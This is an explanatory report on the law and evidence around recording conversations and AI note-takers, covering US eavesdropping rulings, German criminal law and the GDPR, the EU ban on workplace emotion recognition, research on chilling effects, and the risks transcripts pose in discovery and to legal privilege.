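In the Illinois Supreme Court case *People v. Clark* (2014), DeForest Clark had recorded his child support hearing and a hallway conversation with the opposing lawyer. He said there was no court reporter and he wanted to preserve a record of his case.

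The Illinois Supreme Court case *People v. Melongo* (2014) began with a disputed transcript that listed Annabel Melongo as present in court for an arraignment, although the court's own records showed she had not appeared. She secretly recorded three phone calls with a court-reporting supervisor and posted them online. Melongo spent 20 months in jail, according to a Chicago Tribune account cited in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Illinois Supreme Court strikes down eavesdropping law*.

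The court accepted that Illinois could protect private conversations. But the statute also made it a crime to record a loud argument in the street, a political debate in a park or fans yelling at a game. It treated open and secret recording alike, so a person recording in plain view had to hope that a jury would find implied consent. The court struck down the statute because too many of its applications were unconstitutional. It also struck down the related ban on publishing recordings.

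Illinois had no eavesdropping statute for nine months, until the governor signed a new one in December 2014, according to the Illinois State Bar Association (2015). The new law makes it an offense to surreptitiously record a private conversation without everyone's consent. A conversation is private if at least one participant reasonably expects it to be, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Public Act 98-1142*. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB1342* defines "surreptitious" recording as recording by stealth, deception or concealment. A host who uses a clearly labeled meeting bot can argue that nothing was concealed, but that would be harder for someone who runs an invisible app in a private meeting.

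The courts in the Illinois and Oregon cases applied essentially the same test, and both laws covered conversations that nobody expected to be private. Two differences in the laws help explain the different results. Illinois required consent, while Oregon requires notice, and Oregon exempts open recording in many public settings. But the courts also disagreed about how much it mattered that the laws reached such conversations. The Illinois court considered it a serious defect that the law covered the loud street argument, while the Ninth Circuit called such examples "niche".

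### Secret recording as evidence

Some people record secretly because an announcement would defeat the purpose. Project Veritas says that people refuse to talk or change their story once they know they are being recorded. The Rutherford Institute's *A Loss for Transparency, a Win for Government Secrecy* argues that Oregon's law makes it harder for journalists and whistleblowers to expose corruption. Ordinary people may have a more pressing need to record secretly, because an employee who reports a manager's threat or a woman who reports a partner's abuse often has no evidence beyond their own word.

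Oregon's exceptions cover this need unevenly. Suppose a manager makes illegal sexual demands of an employee. If he does it by phone, she may record him. On a video call, she may record him if she reasonably believes she could use the recording in a legal proceeding. In his office, she has to tell him first, unless his conduct amounts to a felony that endangers life. She needs proof just as much in the office. Extending the video-call exception to in-person conversations would fix this without permitting secret recording in general.

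The right to film police is the most settled part of the right to record. The Ninth Circuit noted that every federal appeals court to consider the question protects at least some recording, and many of their cases involved police. Oregon's police exception covers only open recording, and the court let the state bar Project Veritas from secretly recording officers.

The reply is that speakers have an interest in choosing their audience. Christen relied on *Sanders*, which involved a camera hidden in a hat, to argue that people should control who hears their words firsthand. The majority agreed with Oregon that this interest exists even at gatherings open to the public, such as twelve-step groups and religious services. Someone who tells twenty strangers about a relapse accepts that they may repeat the story, but she hasn't agreed to let anyone play back a recording of her telling it.

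Critics answer that other ways of repeating a conversation are just as revealing. In *Project Veritas v. Schmidt*, the free-speech group FIRE points out that Oregon allows secret video and written accounts of a conversation, but not secret audio. The Illinois court called a recording "the best evidence of our words" and noted that someone taking notes may misquote the speaker. That accuracy makes a recording more useful as proof and more damaging when someone spreads it. This favors exceptions for gathering evidence but doesn't justify recording everyone in case something turns out to matter.

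### What new consent laws can require

A law against secretly recording private conversations is fairly likely to survive a constitutional challenge, since both courts accepted that aim. A law that applies whether or not people expect privacy is more vulnerable, and Oregon's survived partly because of its exceptions. California's vetoed SB 1130 would have avoided this problem, because its consent rule applied only where people reasonably expected privacy.

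Requiring notice is also safer than requiring consent, at least in the Ninth Circuit, because the majority relied on the difference between the two. California's section 632 isn't necessarily invalid, since it covers only confidential conversations and, under *Kearney*, adequate notice is enough.

Oregon's exception for conversations involving a police officer survived a constitutional challenge, but an exception for conversations *about* policing would invite strict scrutiny. Lawmakers also have limited power to restrict the publication of recordings. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected people who publish an illegal recording on a matter of public concern if they had no part in making it. Oregon added a matching exception in 2023.

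None of these rulings decides whether a state can make an AI company disclose how long it keeps speech or whether it trains models on that speech. Oregon's law survived partly because it doesn't prescribe a particular message. A law that dictates the content of a disclosure would raise a separate free-speech question. The Ninth Circuit didn't separately analyze Oregon's rule for video calls. When the court explained why the law was narrow, it described the law as covering only face-to-face conversation, although it had quoted the definition that includes video.

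### Does automatic transcription have the same protection?

A reporter who records a public official chooses whom to record and why, but an AI note-taker set to join every meeting, or a wristband that listens all day, records without that choice. The majority in *Project Veritas* left open whether such recording is expressive. Christen contrasted Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose filming was clearly expressive, with a store's security footage scheduled for regular deletion. She said it was "far from obvious" that the security recording was also expressive, and declined to decide.

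Bennett agreed that Oregon should win but would have gone further. He argued that pressing a record button is mechanical and conveys no message, so it isn't automatically speech. On that view, the case for treating recording as speech is even weaker when software starts it automatically from a calendar.

The best argument for protecting automatic recording is that people can't always predict when something important will happen. Someone whose wristband catches a mayor's threat has the same newsworthy evidence as a reporter who planned to record it. But that argument supports a right to publish the threat more clearly than a right to capture the thousands of ordinary conversations around it. Apple's Live Rewind buffers audio automatically, but the wearer chooses when to save from the buffer. A court could protect the choice to save and still let a state regulate the buffer.

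A vendor that keeps speech only to improve its product has an even weaker First Amendment claim. It could cite the Supreme Court's statement, which Christen quoted, that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". The reported rulings against Otter and ConverseNow concern the recording and privacy statutes and do not settle whether the First Amendment protects what those companies do.

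## Germany and the European Union: secret recording as a crime and speech as personal data

Two sets of rules apply to anyone who transcribes a work call in Germany. Section 201 of the Criminal Code punishes secret audio recording, even by a participant in the conversation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, treats people's speech as personal data and applies for as long as anyone keeps the transcript. Complying with one does not guarantee compliance with the other. According to law-faculty slides from MMKH (2026), the Criminal Code supplements data protection law and does not itself permit anyone to process data.

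### What section 201 punishes

German law makes it an offense to record another person's "privately spoken words" without authorization, or to use such a recording or give it to a third party. The quoted phrase comes from the official English translation, published by juris. The penalty is a fine or up to three years in prison, and up to five years for a public official. An attempt is also a crime, and the state may confiscate the device.

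"Privately" here means "non-public". It refers to the audience rather than the subject, so the section protects people who are addressing only each other, though the surroundings also matter. In a Bavarian case published by Gesetze Bayern (2024), a woman walked up to police officers during a check and filmed them with sound without their consent. The officers were speaking only to the people they had stopped, but the court acquitted her because the conversation was in fact public. By the same reasoning, section 201 might not protect a loud conversation in a full café.

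Unless the offender is a public official, prosecutors can act only if the victim files a request within three months of learning of the recording and who made it. An investigation can burden the suspect even without a conviction. HRRS (2025) reports a Federal Constitutional Court decision about a phone that the authorities kept for several months because of a film of a police check. The victim can also sue for damages and an order against further recording, as Universität Duisburg-Essen (2025) warns students who tape lectures.

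Other EU countries have their own recording offenses. In Austria, JUSLINE's *§ 120 StGB Mißbrauch von Tonaufnahme- oder Abhörgeräten* covers using a device to learn of remarks not meant for the user, and passing a recording to an outsider without the speaker's consent. A participant who records a call in Vienna and keeps the recording therefore seems to be safe, but one who uploads it to a transcription company may not be.

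### Is live transcription an audio recording?

German lawyers disagree about whether section 201 covers software that transcribes speech without saving the audio. *Gesprächstranskription* (2026), by the German data protection association GDD, argues that most transcription tools store the audio signal temporarily, which normally makes them recorders in the technical sense, so using one without everyone's consent is a crime. Schmidt, in *AI Transcription of Meetings*, argues that a tool generally falls outside section 201 if it holds audio only in volatile memory and never saves a file. Neither cites a court ruling. GDD relies on a legal article, and Schmidt cites no authority.

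Schmidt's view fits the German statute somewhat better, because the text refers to recording speech onto a "sound carrier" and German courts are not allowed to stretch a criminal statute beyond its wording. A fragment of sound that the software overwrites within moments is hard to compare with a tape. But the argument weakens if the software holds a whole meeting's audio until the transcript is finished. A manager can't easily check how long the software keeps audio, and could face prosecution if the vendor's description is wrong.

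If the buffer doesn't count as a recording, a secret word-for-word transcript by a participant may be lawful under section 201. A separate part of the section forbids using a "listening device" to intercept words not intended for the listener, even if nothing is recorded. It could apply if the manager leaves the call and the software keeps transcribing the others, although it is unclear whether an ordinary laptop is a listening device.

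This dispute does not arise under the GDPR. BayLDA's *15. Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of Bavaria's data protection authority for the private sector, states that automated transcription is processing of personal data whether or not anyone stores the audio. Granola's claim that it doesn't record would not change that conclusion.

### Controllers, processors and legal grounds

The GDPR assigns duties according to who makes the decisions. A *controller* decides why and how to process personal data, while a *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a company transcribes its meetings, the company is normally the controller and the note-taking vendor is its processor. The two need a contract that limits what the vendor may do.

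The controller also needs a legal ground from a list in Article 6. Three are relevant to most meetings:

- *Consent* must be informed, freely given and open to withdrawal at any time. The person has to do something active, such as clicking a button. Silence or a default setting is not enough.
- *Contract* applies only if the transcript is necessary to perform an agreement with the person, for example a training course that promises one. GDD thinks this will be rare, because people can usually negotiate or teach without a transcript.
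- *Legitimate interests* requires a lawful aim, a transcript that is necessary to achieve it, and a balance that does not favor the speakers' interests over the company's.

The law requires financial firms to record certain calls, but according to GDD those duties don't extend to transcripts, so legal obligation is seldom a legal ground for transcription either.

BayLDA states in the heading of its discussion that transcription is possible "not only with consent". It had already told companies, in slides on European guidelines, that the legal grounds have no ranking and that legitimate interests is not a last resort (BayLDA (2024)). The law firm Brandi instead concludes that transcription requires consent unless an agreement with the works council, the employees' elected body, provides another basis. It draws on a 2022 report by Saxony's data protection authority about recorded conversations.

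The Bavarian view is more recent and comes from a regulator, BayLDA, writing specifically about transcription. Under its conditions, a company can't leave transcription on for every meeting and must consider whether handwritten notes or a short record of decisions would do. BayLDA accepts that these alternatives may not work as well for long, complex meetings, international teams, or participants who need captions. It recommends live subtitles without permanent storage as a less intrusive option.

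Some meetings are unsuitable for transcription even when there is a good reason for it. The law firm SKW Schwarz thinks the participants' interests generally outweigh the reasons for a transcript in individual personnel meetings, disciplinary hearings and job interviews.

### Why an employee's consent may not count

Consent is free only if a person can refuse without suffering for it. An employee asked to let a meeting be transcribed may worry about seeming uncooperative to a manager who may later decide on their promotion. The employer can also use the transcript to monitor the employee's performance. An employee can sometimes give valid consent, but the employer would have to show that the employee was free to refuse, and any employee could later withdraw consent.

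BayLDA reports that many companies found consent impractical for these reasons, but Bavaria's state forestry company issued a consent form for video calls as recently as July 2026. The form covers audio, speaker names, transcripts and summaries by Microsoft's Copilot (BaySF's *Einwilligungserklärung zur Teilnahme an Videokonferenzen mit Aufzeichnung und Transkription* (2026)).

A German employer with a works council can negotiate a *works agreement*, which sets binding rules on when the employer may transcribe conversations and what it may do with the transcripts. This gives employees bargaining power that none of them has alone in a meeting. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 (case C-65/23) that such agreements must meet the GDPR's general requirements, including necessity, and that courts may review them fully.

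GDD's *KI-gestützte Transkription von Videokonferenzen* (2026), a set of model rules for companies, says there is a high risk that a court will find a transcript unnecessary. It takes a ruling on cloud-based personnel software to mean that a company may not introduce AI for convenience if manual notes would suffice. Applying the ruling to AI note-takers is an inference, though a reasonable one.

### When the vendor trains on the meeting

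A vendor that trains its own models on meeting data is using the data for its own purpose, so it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. The customer also needs a legal basis for giving the vendor the data for that purpose. GDD's model rules therefore require the contract to exclude training of general AI models unless a separate legal basis supports it.

As under California's extension test, the vendor's actual use matters, so merely being able to train on the speech would not make it a controller. But a vendor that does train faces a different consequence than in California, because the GDPR requires it to justify the training and inform the people whose speech it uses. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interests can justify AI training in some cases. A vendor would find it hard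 to show that they justify training on a private meeting whose participants had never heard of the company.

Voice recognition can also fall under Article 9 of the GDPR, which gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. A company usually needs explicit consent to use such data. BayLDA says ordinary transcription doesn't trigger this rule, even if the software separates speakers by turning their voices into numbers, because the purpose isn't to identify them. GDD's model rules are stricter and allow speakers to be separated only by microphone channel or user account. Both positions depend on what the software does, while Illinois's biometric law may apply to a company that is merely able to identify people.

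### A call in Berlin

A manager at a Berlin engineering company holds a video call with two employees and an outside client to settle a complicated specification. The company has approved an AI note-taker from a US vendor that keeps the audio for three days and doesn't train on it. A works agreement covers the tool. The invitation explains the transcription, and the manager announces it again before turning the tool on.

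1. The company is the controller because it chose the tool and the purpose. The vendor is its processor under a written contract.
2. For the two employees, the company relies on legitimate interests within the limits of the works agreement. It can argue that manual notes of a detailed specification would contain too many errors. That argument would fail for a casual weekly catch-up.
3. The works agreement doesn't bind the client. GDD would require the client's active consent before transcription begins, and the client clicks "agree". BayLDA's reasoning may leave room for legitimate interests here too, but consent is safer. If the client refused, the call would have to go ahead without the tool.
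4. The company must tell all three people the purpose, the storage period, who will receive the data and which system it uses. The invitation does this.
5. The client's click also satisfies section 201. The employees have clicked nothing, but GDD considers it enough under criminal law that they stay and speak after a clear warning. That implied consent would not count as consent under the GDPR, which is why the company needed another ground in step 2.
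6. The data goes to the United States, so the company needs a lawful basis for the transfer. One option is the EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework, under which American companies certify that they follow certain rules. For employees' data, BayLDA expects a certification that covers personnel data or a commitment by the vendor to cooperate with European regulators. An EU court upheld the framework in September 2025, but an appeal was pending when BayLDA wrote its report.
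7. Halfway through, one employee objects. BayLDA says the company must stop processing that person's data from then on and may have to remove or anonymize earlier remarks. The manager pauses the tool for everyone, since it can't reliably skip one voice.
8. Afterwards, each participant may ask for access to their own data and, in some circumstances, its erasure. Before handing over a transcript, the company has to consider the other speakers' rights. It deletes the audio after three days, the period GDD suggests for checking mistakes, and the transcript once it no longer needs it.

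The company has complied with both laws, but only because the employees could veto the recording. Under the GDPR, legitimate interests might have allowed it to override an objection if it had compelling reasons. Section 201 would still have prohibited the recording, because someone who has just objected to an audio recording has not impliedly agreed to it. For tools that record sound, German criminal law therefore comes close to requiring everyone's consent, which the GDPR does not require.

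If the manager had instead secretly used a personal account with a vendor that trains its AI on meetings, the client would not have consented, nobody would have received the required information, and the vendor would have had no contract with the company. The manager could personally face prosecution if the tool recorded audio. The company would probably still have to answer to Berlin's data protection authority, because the manager was acting for work. To prevent this, GDD's rules ban unapproved bots and require organizers to use a waiting room and remove any bot they don't recognize. Those precautions would not reveal an app that captures sound from the manager's own computer.

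### Wearables and the household exemption

The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". Someone who wears a Bee at a family dinner and keeps the summary private can probably rely on this exemption. The Court of Justice has read it narrowly in four cases:

| Case | What the person did | Why the exemption failed |
|---|---|---|
| *Lindqvist* (2003) | A church volunteer in Sweden described her colleagues on a website | Anyone on the internet could read it |
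| *Ryneš* (2014) | A Czech homeowner ran a security camera that also filmed the street and the house opposite | The camera monitored a public space |
| *Jehovan todistajat* (2018) | Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland took notes about people they visited | The preaching was directed at people outside the members' private sphere |
| *Buivids* (2019) | A Latvian man filmed police officers at a station and posted the video online | He made it available to an unlimited audience |

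*Ryneš* is the most important of these for a private wearer. The homeowner lost even though he only wanted to protect his family, and a recorder that runs all day, like his camera, captures strangers in public. The wearer can argue that a fixed camera records one place systematically, while a wristband's recordings are closer to a diary. That argument is plausible for an occasional private note but weak for continuous recording on a train. Work use falls outside the exemption wherever it happens.

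If the exemption does not apply, the wearer becomes a controller, a possibility that BayLDA's report raises in a chapter title. The wearer then needs a legal ground for recording and has to inform the people recorded, which is hardly feasible on a busy street. Even when the exemption applies, it covers only the wearer, and the company that provides the device's cloud service remains subject to the GDPR.

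Section 201 has no household exemption, so a host who secretly records dinner guests' conversation can commit a crime in Germany even if the recording never leaves the house.

### More advice than enforcement

European regulators have so far given companies more advice about transcription than decisions to follow. BayLDA issued its guidance after companies asked it a growing number of questions in 2025, as common videoconferencing systems added transcription. In March 2026, the European Data Protection Board was still working on guidelines about legitimate interests and about how the EU's AI Act interacts with the GDPR, according to DSK's *Protokoll* (2026), the minutes of a conference of Germany's data protection authorities. The chair opened that online meeting by telling participants about an audio recording for the minutes.

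The authorities can order a company to stop processing data and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But their capacity is limited. BayLDA received just under 10,000 submissions in 2025, 61% more than the year before, and had 43 staff positions. That is roughly 230 submissions per position, covering every kind of data protection problem.

About two-thirds of them were formal complaints. BayLDA's president, Michael Will, writes that a growing number evidently result from recommendations by AI tools, and that many people use data protection complaints to gain an advantage in another dispute. He suggests letting authorities choose which cases to pursue according to risk. That could free staff to examine a widely used AI note-taker, but someone who complains about a single secretly transcribed meeting might get no help.

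### The ban on reading emotions at work

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans selling systems for that purpose. GDD warns that the ban may cover transcription tools that detect moods. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

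In the Berlin call, a feature that judged from the employees' voices whether they were bored or angry would be illegal, even with their consent or a works agreement. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data such as a person's voice or face, so it does not cover software that rates the mood of a written transcript. The gap is considerable, because a language model can describe an employee as frustrated from the words alone. The GDPR still applies to that description, and the company would have trouble showing that it needed it to document a specification.

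Under the guidelines, the ban prevents a call center from using voice analysis to track its workers' anger, but not its callers'. A product like RingCentral's, which analyzed the tone of people phoning a dental clinic, could therefore fall outside the ban if it assessed only the callers.

### How this differs from American law

The American cases mostly concern consent and the vendor's role. Under the GDPR, the company that decides to transcribe must justify doing so even if no one objects, and must be able to explain why notes would not have been enough. Neither the Wiretap Act nor CIPA requires a host to show that a transcript is necessary.

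Enforcement differs at least as much. California's fixed damages make class actions against vendors worthwhile. The GDPR allows people to sue for financial loss or distress, but the Court of Justice has ruled that they must prove the violation harmed them. Most people will find it easier to complain to a data protection authority, which is free but leaves them dependent on the authority's resources.

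A participant who secretly makes an audio recording of a conversation may be committing a crime in both Germany and California. An employee in Berlin who learns of such a recording can ask prosecutors to act, and can demand to see the transcript without suing. Justin Brewer, whose Zoom call Otter transcribed, would have had the same rights of access in Germany, but probably could not have claimed a fixed sum in damages.

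## Whether being recorded changes what people say

Recording-consent laws rest partly on a prediction that people will speak less freely if they think someone may be recording them. When fear of being recorded makes people hold back lawful speech, lawyers call it a chilling effect. To measure this effect, a researcher would have to compare similar conversations with and without recording. Most of the evidence on AI transcription comes from surveys, interviews and users' impressions, which don't make that comparison.

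Being recorded can change what people say for the better. If a manager skips a sexist joke because an AI note-taker is running, his colleagues are better off. Recording does harm when it leads someone to withhold a doubt or a symptom that the others needed to hear about.

### Three reasons to hold back

People may keep quiet for three different reasons, which call for different remedies:

- *Someone is listening now.* An employee doesn't criticize the boss because the boss is in the room. Recording makes this worse only if it adds a listener, such as an absent colleague or a vendor's staff.
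- *The words will be kept.* The others would have forgotten a clumsy remark by lunchtime, but they can reread a transcript next year.
- *Someone may analyze the words or use them as evidence.* Software can rate the speaker's mood, and an opposing lawyer can quote one sentence without the rest.

Live captions that disappear mainly raise the first concern, while a stored, searchable transcript raises all three. *WSCoach* (Zhang, Janaka and colleagues, 2025) tested smart glasses that listen for filler words and swearing and alert the wearer with a sound. Three of 12 participants worried about live processing even if the glasses stored nothing, and six found stored recordings more invasive. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that storage itself bothers people.

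*I, Robot?* (2025) is the diary of a researcher who communicates through a device that speaks typed words. For the study, the device also logged those words, which was the main change. The author became guarded about phrasing, even with close friends, and describes this as an automatic response to knowing that the words were stored. To complain to a friend about a neighbor, the author went back to an old notes app that kept no log. The friend was the audience either way, so the log best explains the switch. But the evidence comes from one person, who was both researcher and subject.

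### The prediction in *United States v. White*

The best-known statement of the chilling argument comes from a 1971 Supreme Court case about a drug investigation. An informer wore a hidden radio transmitter, and federal agents listened to his conversations with the suspect. Four justices said the agents did not need a warrant, reasoning that anyone who confides in another person risks having that person repeat or record what they say.

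In dissent, Justice John Marshall Harlan argued that people talk casually because they can count on listeners to miss things, forget them or repeat them inexactly, and that a transmitter removes that protection. If the practice became common, he wrote, it might "smother that spontaneity" found in "frivolous, impetuous, sacrilegious, and defiant discourse". He also quoted the privacy scholar Alan Westin, who foresaw a time when everyone could carry a tiny recorder everywhere and warned that allowing one party to consent to eavesdropping could then "choke off much vital social exchange". Congress had adopted a one-party consent rule three years before the decision.

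Harlan offered no measurements to support his claim that people would choose their words more carefully if they suspected that someone was transmitting and transcribing their conversations. He thought authority was "hardly required" for it. The claim is believable, but it leaves open how much people would hold back and for how long.

His argument also needs adjustment before it applies to AI note-takers. He was writing about government listening, which he wanted a judge to approve in advance. He distinguished live listening by an outsider from a tape made by a participant, which he had accepted in *Lopez v. United States* (1963). He admitted, though, that his new reasoning might undercut part of that opinion. A note-taker that sends speech to a vendor during the meeting falls between live listening by an outsider and a participant's tape.

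A secret recording can't inhibit someone who doesn't suspect it, but if secret recording becomes common enough, people will suspect it everywhere and say less. If a rule reliably ensured that people were told when they were being recorded, they might say less in those meetings, but they could relax in the others.

### AI note-takers in meetings

The largest dataset comes from Read AI, a company that sells a note-taker. Its *Power Dynamics in Meetings* (2026) covers 159,870 online and hybrid meetings over 60 days. Women spoke about 9% more than men relative to their share of the participants, and managers spoke only about 3% more than other staff. Earlier research generally found that men and senior people dominate meetings, so Read AI suggests that people watch how much they talk when they know a tool is capturing it.

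The data can't establish that recording made meetings more balanced, because the company's software was present in every meeting. Organizations that bought it may already have had more balanced meetings. The company also inferred each person's gender from their first name. The report warns that correlation isn't causation, and Rebecca Hinds, who worked on the analysis, says in Katie Couric Media's *The Hidden "Taxes" Women Pay at Work* that nobody knows what the same meetings would have looked like without the tool. Stoller (2026) nevertheless reported in *AI notetakers are creating HR nightmares* that recorded meetings "lead" junior staff to speak nearly as much as managers.

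Other figures in the report don't fit the company's explanation easily. In hybrid meetings, people in the conference room spoke more than five times as much as remote participants, although the software was present for both. Read AI suggests that people sitting together forget about the software. Women switched off both camera and microphone 19% more often than men, which the company treats as a sign of withdrawal. If the company's main explanation is right, recording inhibits the people who would otherwise have talked too much.

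Granola has the opposite commercial interest because it sells its app as an alternative to visible bots. Neither company has published the comparison that would settle the matter.

Surveys of employees mostly ask whether they would accept recording. *AutoMeet* (2025) asked 41 people in automotive engineering whether they would let software record their meetings to write the minutes. On a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no), the average answer was 1.59 and the median was 1. But the question included a promise that the recording would be deleted after processing and never used for anything else, which is more than Otter promises. When asked for reasons against recording, 12 people mentioned personal or confidential data, four mentioned general discomfort and four mentioned deliberate misuse.

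*REMORA* (2026) found a similar mix of worry and acceptance. Of 50 people asked about an assistant that remembers conversations, 46 had at least slight privacy concerns, yet 32 answered "yes" or "maybe" to one that listens with consent. Neither survey measures candor, since a person can agree to be recorded and still say less. Korn Ferry's *Are You Recording This?* addresses candor more directly. It reports that leaders' biggest worry about recorded meetings is that people will stop thinking aloud and challenging ideas, though this finding doesn't show how often that happens.

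Some people, however, find a human listener more inhibiting than a machine. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), five of 15 people interviewed by an AI felt more comfortable or more willing to share because they didn't feel observed or judged, even though the software was processing every answer. Some of the 15 gave shallower answers, though. *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026) cites an analysis of 39 earlier studies in which people disclosed more to computer questionnaires than to face-to-face interviewers. But a meeting with an AI note-taker has human listeners as well as a machine.

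### Recorded medical visits

Many patients surveyed at NYU Langone expected to hold something back if their doctor used an AI scribe. Reports from actual visits suggest a smaller effect.

- In *Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health*, a clinician who treats eating disorders had worried that patients would be less open, but found that the scribe "actually hasn't been a barrier". At first, however, the clinician chose which patients to ask. Another expected to leave the scribe off for patients with delusions about listening devices.
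- In *Recruitment and Participation of Black Home Health Care Patients*, most clinicians noticed no substantial change when they recorded visits for research. Some suspected that patients were less willing to discuss sensitive topics, while others saw patients participate more.
- *Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication* cites older research in which more than 95% of filmed patients said that they had not felt uneasy or withheld anything because of the camera.

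The last result is the strongest of these because patients know what they left out, which clinicians can only guess. But patients who dislike cameras tend to refuse filming, so the sample probably leaves out the people filming would have affected most. *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* acknowledges that the favorable Stanford survey did not specifically assess communication, privacy or trust, so the survey doesn't help show whether recording changes what patients say.

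Doctors' choices distort the evidence in the same way. One of the Toronto doctors Huang and colleagues interviewed usually didn't mention the scribe in very sensitive appointments with patients who were new to it. A simple comparison of visits with and without a scribe would therefore set easier conversations against harder ones.

The scribes also changed what doctors said. Some began describing their examinations aloud so that the software would capture the findings, and 10 of the 17 thought patients understood more as a result. Doctors still kept some thoughts to themselves. After finding a lump, one told the patient that it needed investigation and later wrote in the record that the mass was "concerning". The doctor held back because of the patient in the room, which is the first of the three reasons and has little to do with storage.

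### Getting used to the microphone

Psychologists have long asked volunteers to wear an Electronically Activated Recorder, which captures snippets of sound through the day. A 2007 study found that participants complied well over both shorter and longer periods (*An empirical analysis of the obtrusiveness of and participants' compliance...*).

Manson and Robbins (2017), in *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)*, repeated the test under California's all-party rule. Their participants wore a button with a picture of a microphone and the words "This conversation may be recorded". They found the recorder less intrusive and reported fewer lapses in wearing it than participants in the earlier research, so a visible warning did not obviously make the recorder more burdensome.

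These results are evidence against a large and lasting chilling effect, at least for the wearer. They show much less about everyone else, because the wearers had volunteered, the device caught only fragments, and the recordings went to researchers with no power over the wearers' jobs. The friend who read the button also had a different stake in the conversation from the wearer.

People who get used to a recorder can also forget about it and say things they would not want on record. Stoller describes meetings in which some employees leave the call but an AI assistant keeps recording. It captures the others gossiping, then emails the transcript to the whole team. Those employees would probably have been better off speaking less freely.

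### Surveillance online

The best-known numbers on chilling effects come from studies of government surveillance. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency could monitor, which let researchers compare people's behavior before and after.

Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), counted views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30% after the 2013 Snowden disclosures, depending on the comparison, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google search data from the United States and other countries. They had people rate how likely each search term was to get the user into trouble with the government. Searches for the terms rated riskiest fell by a few percent after the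 disclosures.

Both studies measured what large numbers of people did, not what they said they would do. But total views don't show why any one reader stayed away, and other news may have affected interest in terrorism. Reading an article alone is also quite different from talking. People seem to have changed their behavior after learning that monitoring was possible, without knowing whether anyone was watching them. This is the finding that best applies to AI transcription, and Harlan's argument depends on the same reaction.

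Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) studied something closer to conversation, people's willingness to discuss news on Facebook. She reminded some of her 255 participants that the government monitors online activity, then showed all of them a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State and asked how willing they would be to comment on it, share it or write about the subject themselves. Among participants who thought surveillance was justified, the reminder made those who believed they held a minority opinion less willing to do so. It did not have that effect on participants who thought surveillance was unjustified.

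So the reminder silenced only some people, and those who approved of monitoring were more affected. The experiment measured how willing people said they were to post about a hypothetical item. A remark to six colleagues may feel safer or riskier than a public comment. A government can impose worse penalties than an employer, but an employee has more reason to think the boss will read the transcript.

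### How a transcript becomes evidence

Written minutes leave out most of a conversation, while an AI transcript keeps the jokes, the guesses and the statements that someone corrected a minute later, often from meetings nobody would once have recorded. In discovery, each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. Lawyers for employees now routinely ask for meeting recordings, transcripts and summaries, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, cited in PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026).

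A company can't avoid this by leaving its transcripts with the vendor, because a party may have to produce documents it controls even if someone else stores them. Bloomberg Government notes that courts will have to work out who controls AI notes. Deleting the notes on a schedule is generally lawful, but a company that expects a lawsuit has to keep what may be relevant. Even after a company hands over a transcript, the other side can dispute its accuracy.

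Attorney-client privilege normally keeps confidential legal advice out of discovery, but a client can lose it by sharing the advice with outsiders. An AI note-taker puts the privilege at risk because its vendor receives the conversation and the software may send notes to people who don't need the advice.

The second risk is easier to establish. Arielle Patrick, a corporate adviser quoted by Angelo (2026), says she has often seen clients lose privilege because an AI note-taker sent notes from a confidential meeting to a group "without a lawyer in copy". Privilege depends mostly on who received the advice and why, so whether a lawyer was copied in does not by itself decide whether the notes are protected.

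It is less clear that a vendor's access alone destroys privilege, since law firms send confidential messages through email companies every day. Opponents have a better argument that privilege is lost if the vendor may train on the conversation or share it than if its contract forbids both. ABC News reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a criminal defendant to give prosecutors documents he had created for his lawyers, because he had already shared them with Anthropic's Claude. He had shared them himself, so the case doesn't settle whether privilege survives when a lawyer chooses an AI note-taker under a confidentiality agreement.

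A separate protection, called work product, covers material prepared because of expected litigation. It may apply to a transcript of a strategy meeting, but probably not to a transcript of a weekly sales call that became relevant later.

### What bar associations tell lawyers

Lawyers have professional duties beyond the recording statutes. According to Bloomberg Government, secret recording is generally not automatically unethical if it is lawful and involves no deceit, although some judges have penalized lawyers for it anyway. Clients get more protection. In 2001 the American Bar Association's ethics committee could not agree on whether a lawyer may secretly record a client, but it agreed that doing so is inadvisable.

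The New York City Bar Association's Formal Opinion 2025-6, issued in December 2025, calls for lawyers to get a client's consent before using AI to record or transcribe their conversations, although New York's recording law requires only one party to agree. Clients may tell a lawyer things they would tell nobody else, so they have good reason to ask where the transcript will go.

### Are lawyers right to remove note-takers?

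In May 2026, The New York Times reported that corporate lawyers had begun removing AI note-takers before meetings start, according to PYMNTS. Justin Daniels, an Atlanta lawyer, told the Associated Press that he won't discuss anything substantive until the note-taker is off. Amy Dufrane, who runs a human-resources certification body, thinks companies shouldn't use the tools at all. She suggests telling the other participants that company policy forbids recording, so employees don't have to seem difficult (ABC News).

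Daniels is a clear example of someone who holds back because a note-taking tool is on, but this does little harm because he says what he needs to once it is off. Such caution is sensible for legal advice, settlement talks and personnel disputes. A lawyer can take notes by hand, and the people present lose little except convenience.

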